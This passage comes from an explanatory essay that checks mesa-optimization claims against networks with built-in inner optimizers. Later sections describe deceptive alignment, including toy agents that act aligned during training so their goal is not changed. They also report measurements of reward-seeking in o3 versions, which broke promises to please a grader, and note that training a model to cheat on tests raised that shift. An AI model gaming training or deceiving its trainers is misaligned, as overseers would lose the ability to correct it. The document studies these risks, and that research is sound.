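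The recall results also count against the original hypothesis. If transformers worked mainly by approximating this least-squares problem, a layer that solves it almost exactly should not score ten points lower than they do. A transformer can look up any earlier token, while MesaNet has to compress all of them into a fixed-size memory. Language models may still do something like regression on some tasks, but they also rely on lookup.

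On the task of telling whether a bit string has an odd or even number of 1s, which Anil and colleagues also used, MesaNet succeeded only after its designers made the inner optimization almost irrelevant. A layer with a simple memory can solve this task by reversing the memory's sign at each 1, which requires a negative forgetting factor. In MesaNet, a negative factor can make some of the weights ζ_i negative, so that fitting those pairs badly lowers the objective, which may then have no minimum. The researchers restored a minimum by keeping the penalties in Λ at 49 or more. With penalties that large, H hardly affects the solution and the layer behaves almost like linear attention. MesaNet then solved the task perfectly, but the researchers considered this a flaw because the solver no longer contributed anything.

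## Which claims about mesa-optimizers these networks can test

MesaNet solved the odd-or-even task only once its solver had stopped contributing, so installing an optimizer does not ensure that a network will rely on it. This matters for one of seven claims that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019. They argued from theory, because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Networks with an explicit inner procedure can test some of the claims directly:

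| Claim | Testable with these networks? |
|---|---|
| Training tends to produce optimizers where search helps | Partly |
| A model can do well in training with the wrong objective | Yes |
| The mismatch shows when conditions change | Yes |
| Stronger inner optimization makes a mismatch worse | Yes |
| The objective can be read from the internals | Partly |
| Hard-coding an optimizer removes the pressure to learn another | Partly |
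| A model may behave well in training in order to keep its objective | No |

### Whether these inner procedures count

The verdicts depend on what counts as an optimizer, a term Hubinger called "notoriously difficult to define" on AXRP. The 2019 definition requires only an explicit objective and a search over outputs, plans or strategies. A sparse coding network meets this definition because it searches for a signal with a low Lasso loss. But Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures carry over to the real world. The sparse coding network has no model of the world and cannot plan, so a critic can reasonably object that it has little in common with a dangerous mesa-optimizer.

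This objection is weaker against the claim that training on outputs alone can leave a wrong inner objective in place, because the two nested problems have the same form whether the inner variable is an image or a plan. It is stronger against claims that a system could hide its objective from its trainers, since the system would have to represent that they exist. MuZero is an intermediate case because it searches over actions with a learned model of its environment.

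Abram Demski raised a different objection in *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to the 2019 work. Demski argues that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. In selection, a system can try any option, evaluate it, and output only the final choice. In control, it gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course with each sensor reading, but it cannot fly a second path for comparison. The 2019 definition covers only selection, so it excludes thermostats. It also excludes plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated environments with no apparent search or stored target.

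Unrolled networks, energy networks and optimization layers are selection processes, because only their final state matters. Test-time training layers are closer to control. They produce outputs as they update and cannot go back to revise them, and the text may change subject along the way. Demski treats the two categories as loose clusters and notes that one often contains the other. A chess program has one attempt at each game, but it picks each move by searching through many possible moves. A controller could be badly misaligned without planning, and experiments on inner searches provide little evidence about that danger.

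### Training tends to produce optimizers where search helps

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is most useful in varied environments. Training can fit detailed rules for every situation, but it has to divide its effort among them, while a search at run time can concentrate on the situation at hand. They measure effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Suppose that training can supply P bits, that building a search worth x bits costs f(x), and that N situations each need a completely different response. The total for each situation is then

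$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x .$$

If P = 1,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², the best choice with 10 situations is x = 5, so search supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits each situation receives. With 40 situations, the best choice rises to x = 20, and search supplies 20 of the 35 bits.

A search can also be shorter to describe than the behaviour it produces. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a program that solves mazes, so training that favours simple networks might find the program even if it uses only one maze. Other pressures work against search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed optimizer may be useless. Limits on computing time favour rules worked out in advance. Critics of the formula add that a search needs accurate information about the options, their consequences and their value, so how hard it is to build one depends heavily on the environment.

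Networks with a built-in optimizer can show whether search helps, which is the premise of the argument that training can produce mesa-optimizers. They cannot show that training would have produced an optimizer if none had been built in. The evidence on whether search helps is mixed. Energy descent solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, and it solved more of them when it ran for more steps. But a plain two-layer network did as well as Singh's equilibrium model on a logic task, and MesaNet's nearly exact solver did only slightly better than a single gradient step.

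The regression transformers are closer to the claim because nobody programmed their gradient steps, but a gradient step was also the best that a single layer could compute. The evidence that real in-context learning appears only with diverse training data fits the formula, in which the advantage of search grows with N. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the network runs out of capacity to memorize separate answers.

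### A wrong objective that does well in training

Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways a wrong mesa-objective can go unnoticed. In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective correlates with the base objective during training. For example, a cleaning robot might maximize how often it sweeps a dusty floor, which keeps the floor clean until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another might maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and start vacuuming soil from a potted plant instead of cleaning the floor. In approximate alignment, the model cannot represent the base objective exactly. In suboptimality alignment, a defect in the model's search hides the wrong objective.

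Suboptimality alignment is the easiest to reproduce, because the defect can be as simple as stopping early, and an experimenter can vary when the search stops. The two-step network of the first section moves halfway to θ at each step, and its output should be 3. If it trains with N steps instead of two, training sets

$$\theta = \frac{3}{1-2^{-N}} .$$

This puts the inner minimum at 6 for a one-step search, 4 for two steps, 3.43 for three and 3.003 for ten, so training moves the minimum farther from the right answer when the search is shorter.

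Hubinger and colleagues also expected that penalizing computing time would favour wrong objectives, but for a different reason. A model that pursues a proxy doesn't have to work out how its actions affect the base objective. Humans evolved to dislike pain, so a child avoids stubbing a toe without calculating the effect on its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

Approximate alignment also has close counterparts. Effland and colleagues' image filters were too simple to describe natural images, and the linear cost predictors in decision-focused learning could not represent curved costs. In both cases, the output that minimized the inner objective differed from the best output, and training compensated for the difference where possible.

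Proxy alignment often arises because two objectives fit the training data equally well. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on, so an agent that maximizes button presses behaves the same as one that maximizes lamplight. The network that predicted the wrong costs but always picked the lower-cost option is a similar case. But the agents in the lamp example can bring about the events they maximize, whereas most of these networks cannot affect their surroundings. Testing that part of the claim requires planners with learned objectives.

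These networks confirm that a model can reach a low outer loss with the wrong inner objective, but they do not show how often a learned optimizer would have such an objective. Hubinger and colleagues also predict that a model first becomes competent at pursuing a proxy and only later, if at all, acquires the right objective. Researchers could test this prediction by measuring both gaps at regular intervals during training, in networks that learn their inner objective.

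### Mismatches under new conditions

Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might still find the doors, go to the furniture, or wander about. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about the agent that goes to the furniture, because it keeps its abilities in the new maze but uses them to pursue the wrong objective.

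To distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective from one that has become incompetent, an experimenter needs to know how well the agent is doing on its own objective. This is possible when the inner objective is explicit. When Lee and colleagues changed the direction of travel on their street grid, the solver still found the lowest-cost route according to the predicted costs, but the regret of the SPO+ network rose sharply. This is a clear case of competent search for the wrong thing, as is the learned optimizer that moved along the line x = y to the origin even though nothing in the gradient favored that path.

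In many other failures under new conditions, the search itself failed. Learned ISTA steps probably diverged on a few unusually large signals, and VeLO became unstable on a very large language model. The inner loss also got worse in those cases. Some mismatches did no harm. For example, SPO+ kept its advantage in the knapsack problem after the weight limit changed.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a model's behaviour in a new environment to follow the mesa-objective, because the model computes its actions from that objective. This fits a network that solves its inner problem exactly, but one that stops early may follow neither the mesa-objective nor the base objective, as happened with the two-step network on a steeper input.

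The claim is therefore testable, and it is true of some networks. A mismatch shows up only when the new conditions break the regularity that hid it.

### Stronger inner optimization

A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective could become more harmful as its search improves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that can meet its objective with either a simple strategy or a complicated one. Only the simple strategy also serves the base objective, so the model behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated one.

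Adding inner steps to a trained network tests this directly. Write S for the solution gap, O for the objective gap, and e for the distance between the output and the best output under the outer objective. These three distances are the sides of a triangle, so

$$|O-S| \;\le\; e \;\le\; O+S .$$

As a converging procedure takes more steps, S shrinks to zero and e approaches O. Solving the inner problem fully therefore makes the output worse only if e was smaller than O when the procedure stopped, meaning that the two gaps partly cancelled. In the two-step network they cancelled completely, so further steps can only make the output worse.

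The claim is testable, but it is false as a general rule because the effect of extra steps varied across experiments. Extra steps harmed the energy networks that Amos and Yarats trained by gradient descent, as well as many looped language models. They made little difference to deep equilibrium models on familiar problems, and they helped the Sudoku network and the path-independent maze networks. In one meta-learning test, they first helped and then hurt.

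When the inner objective has a single minimum, the final error cannot exceed the objective gap. The 2019 paper's concern was extreme actions, which require more freedom. A linear energy with no minimum provides that freedom, since each step takes the output farther away. Relaxing a solver's constraints also provides it. When Lee and colleagues let a portfolio solver bet against stocks, regret rose, and it rose more for the network trained through an OptNet layer than for the more accurate predictor.

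### Reading the objective from the internals

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a model's mesa-objective, which depends only on its internal workings, from its behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its choices. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though an uninteresting one, such as behaving like a bottle cap.

People could misread the objective of the networks in the earlier sections, even though these should be the easiest networks to interpret because their designers wrote the objective down. ALISTA looks like a Lasso solver, but Lasso solutions are not fixed points of its layers. One version of CRATE's attention step raised the quantity it was derived to lower. Test-time training layers did about as well when researchers reversed the inner step and retrained the network.

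Even an accurate reading of a network's energy function can lead to wrong predictions of its output. With the energy −y·x·sin(x), past behaviour is a better guide than the formula to the output after the usual ten steps, but predicting the output of a longer run requires both the formula and the number of steps.

Changing a network and observing the result was usually more informative than reading its code. These networks are also useful for practicing interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. One team could train a network with a known inner objective and give another team only the weights. The second team would try to recover the objective and use it to predict the network's outputs on new inputs or with more steps. The first team could then check the answer.

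The claim is only partly testable because a learned optimizer might have no separate objective to find. Some critics of the 2019 account expect capable systems to be more like humans, with broad abilities but no single goal they consistently pursue. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

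### Hard-coding an optimizer

If designers supply a strong search, a network gains less from learning its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this could make mesa-optimizers less likely. Supplying the search would also let designers train the objective directly. A network could learn to predict the base objective while a separate solver acts on the predictions. Training could then correct a wrong prediction even when it led to a good action.

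The street-grid experiment illustrates the benefit of training a network directly on the costs, since the network trained this way did far better than SPO+ after the change of direction. Hubinger and colleagues caution that even a directly trained objective can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

Another argument for hard-coding comes from what engineers build deliberately. The strongest reasons to expect mesa-optimizers concern competitiveness, since search at run time is supposed to help a network generalize. If so, engineers should be building it into their networks. Researchers have put optimization layers into systems for language, robotics and power grids, although in 2019 some people took the apparent lack of such designs as evidence against mesa-optimizers. In one case, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained together with a built-in solver, did slightly better than a plain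 model with 340 million.

On this argument, the trend makes large general-purpose networks more likely to develop optimizers by accident, but it also suggests building optimizers in as a remedy. Engineers can understand and control a search that they wrote. If including it does not reduce performance, training does not favor developing another. Research on built-in optimizers would then speed up the development of safe systems more than that of unsafe ones, although it would speed up both.

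The argument establishes only that this direction deserves some attention from safety researchers, not that it is a good one for them to work on. A network with a built-in optimizer could still learn another one, so building one in would have to be one safeguard among several, along with tools for finding out what a model knows and perhaps one or two new ideas.

Several results also suggest that a network can leave its optimizer idle or use it for something other than search. In Singh's equilibrium model, the solver barely moved from its starting point and the readout did the computation. Networks with reversed inner steps used the update, but not for the loss's intended purpose. The presence of a solver in the code did not show, in either case, that the network was using it to search.

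MesaNet can be used to test the claim because designers can choose how many steps its solver takes. An experimenter could train otherwise identical networks with 0, 1, 5 and 30 solver steps on regression problems, then probe the other layers for the inverse-matrix product that von Oswald and colleagues found in ordinary transformers. If the claim is right, the probes should find less of it as the solver takes more steps. The experimenter could also give some networks a solver for the wrong objective, to see whether their other layers learn to solve the right problem.

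An existing result points in the expected direction. Von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer network with a built-in solver predicted better than standard seven-layer transformers, so the extra layers were apparently unnecessary. But that comparison covered only predictions and did not show what the remaining layers computed. The proposed experiment would also show only whether a built-in solver displaces a learned version of the same solver. A regression solver does not help with planning, so any pressure to learn to plan would remain.

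### Behaving well in order to keep an objective

In deceptive alignment, a model with the wrong objective behaves well during training so that training won't change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. After each of the first two episodes, but not later, training replaces the robot's objective if it has gone to B. The robot therefore reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it goes to A in the first two episodes.

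Deceptive alignment requires a mesa-optimizer to have an objective that extends across parameter updates, to have some model of the selection process and what it rewards, and to expect the threat of modification to end. The inner procedures in the earlier sections meet none of these conditions. They minimize E(z, θ) with θ fixed, and E does not depend on the value of θ after the next update. Test-time training layers carry weights from one token to the next but reset them for each new text. A learned optimizer keeps a memory while it trains another network, but it has no information about its own training. Failing to find deception in these networks would therefore not be evidence against the claim about deceptive alignment.

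Programmers can add the missing parts by hand. In one toy simulation, training rewards an agent for outputs close to 0, but the agent's own objective is for every output, now and later, to be close to its current goal θ. The agent chooses c and outputs cθ, so it outputs its goal when c = 1 and what training rewards when c = 0. After each training episode, gradient descent on the squared output changes θ, with larger changes when c is larger.

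A smaller version shows the trade-off. Let θ = 1, and suppose that one training episode multiplies θ by 1 − c². The agent then outputs its goal in three more episodes without training. With c = 1, the agent loses nothing in the training episode, but training resets its goal to 0, so it loses 1 in each later episode, measured against the original goal. With c = 0, it loses 1 in the training episode and nothing afterwards. The total loss is lowest, at about 0.43, when c is about 0.45.

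The simulation had 20 training episodes and 80 later ones, so the agent had more reason to protect its goal, and its best starting value of c was only 0.03. In a second run, training continued through all 100 episodes. The agent still started with c at 0.05, which slowed the change in its goal but did not prevent it, and θ fell from 0.8 to 0.08 by the end.

The programmer hard-coded the agent's goal, made it span all episodes, and gave the agent complete knowledge of the training schedule. The simulation therefore shows that deception can be the best policy for such an agent, but not that training would produce one.

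Another toy agent learned more of its behaviour. Training rewarded it for climbing a grid while staying near a diagonal line, and human control ended at a certain height. The agent learned its own model of the loss, but its programmer supplied information about when control ended and how gradient descent would change its parameters. After the programmer fixed a bug, 2 of 20 runs were deceptively aligned, though less markedly than before, and 11 were mostly or fully aligned.

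Experiments on nested training have produced something like the first condition without anyone specifying it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained agents on a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by one point. The agents were supposed to maximize only their current reward, so they should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training they almost never did. When an outer loop trained several agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, agents in large populations often cooperated.

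An outer loop that evaluates agents over longer periods can favor giving up immediate reward for a later benefit, even if the inner loss ignores that benefit. This does not fully explain the cooperation, which also appeared when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the outer loop compares scores. Moving the agents between copies of the environment largely removed the effect in this game but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

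Each agent's policy was a single number, so none of them had a plan or a model of training. The experiment shows that training can favour behaviour that brings benefits across updates, but not that training can give a model an objective that extends across them.

### Tests on large models

A deceptive model would also need to know which behavior training rewards. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes testing where an agent's objective comes from by showing the agent its reward as part of its input. If the experimenter later changes the displayed reward and the agent pursues the new one, its objective refers to something in its surroundings. If the agent continues to pursue the old one, training has stored the objective in its weights.

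Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a related test on language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is an automated process that scores outputs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred one kind of behaviour while users or the developer preferred the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. The documents included both preferences because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing and change its behaviour to help them.

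The researchers first checked the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. One task forced a choice between completing the work and keeping a promise to be honest:

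| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale that the researchers use to compare tasks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader on programming style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, also rose during the run. The results changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader. These measurements follow a change through training, which few of the studies of explicit inner optimizers do.

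In a separate experiment, training a model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Large language models can know about their own training, which unrolled and equilibrium networks cannot. But researchers cannot write down a language model's inner objective and evaluate it at every step, as they can with those networks. The results do not show whether o3 runs an internal search, because learned habits that respond to beliefs about the grader could produce the same numbers. Højmark and colleagues also deliberately count two kinds of model as reward-seeking, one that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification. Only a model of the second kind, seeking reward to protect some other objective, would be deceptively aligned, and in this test it could side with the grader as often as the first.
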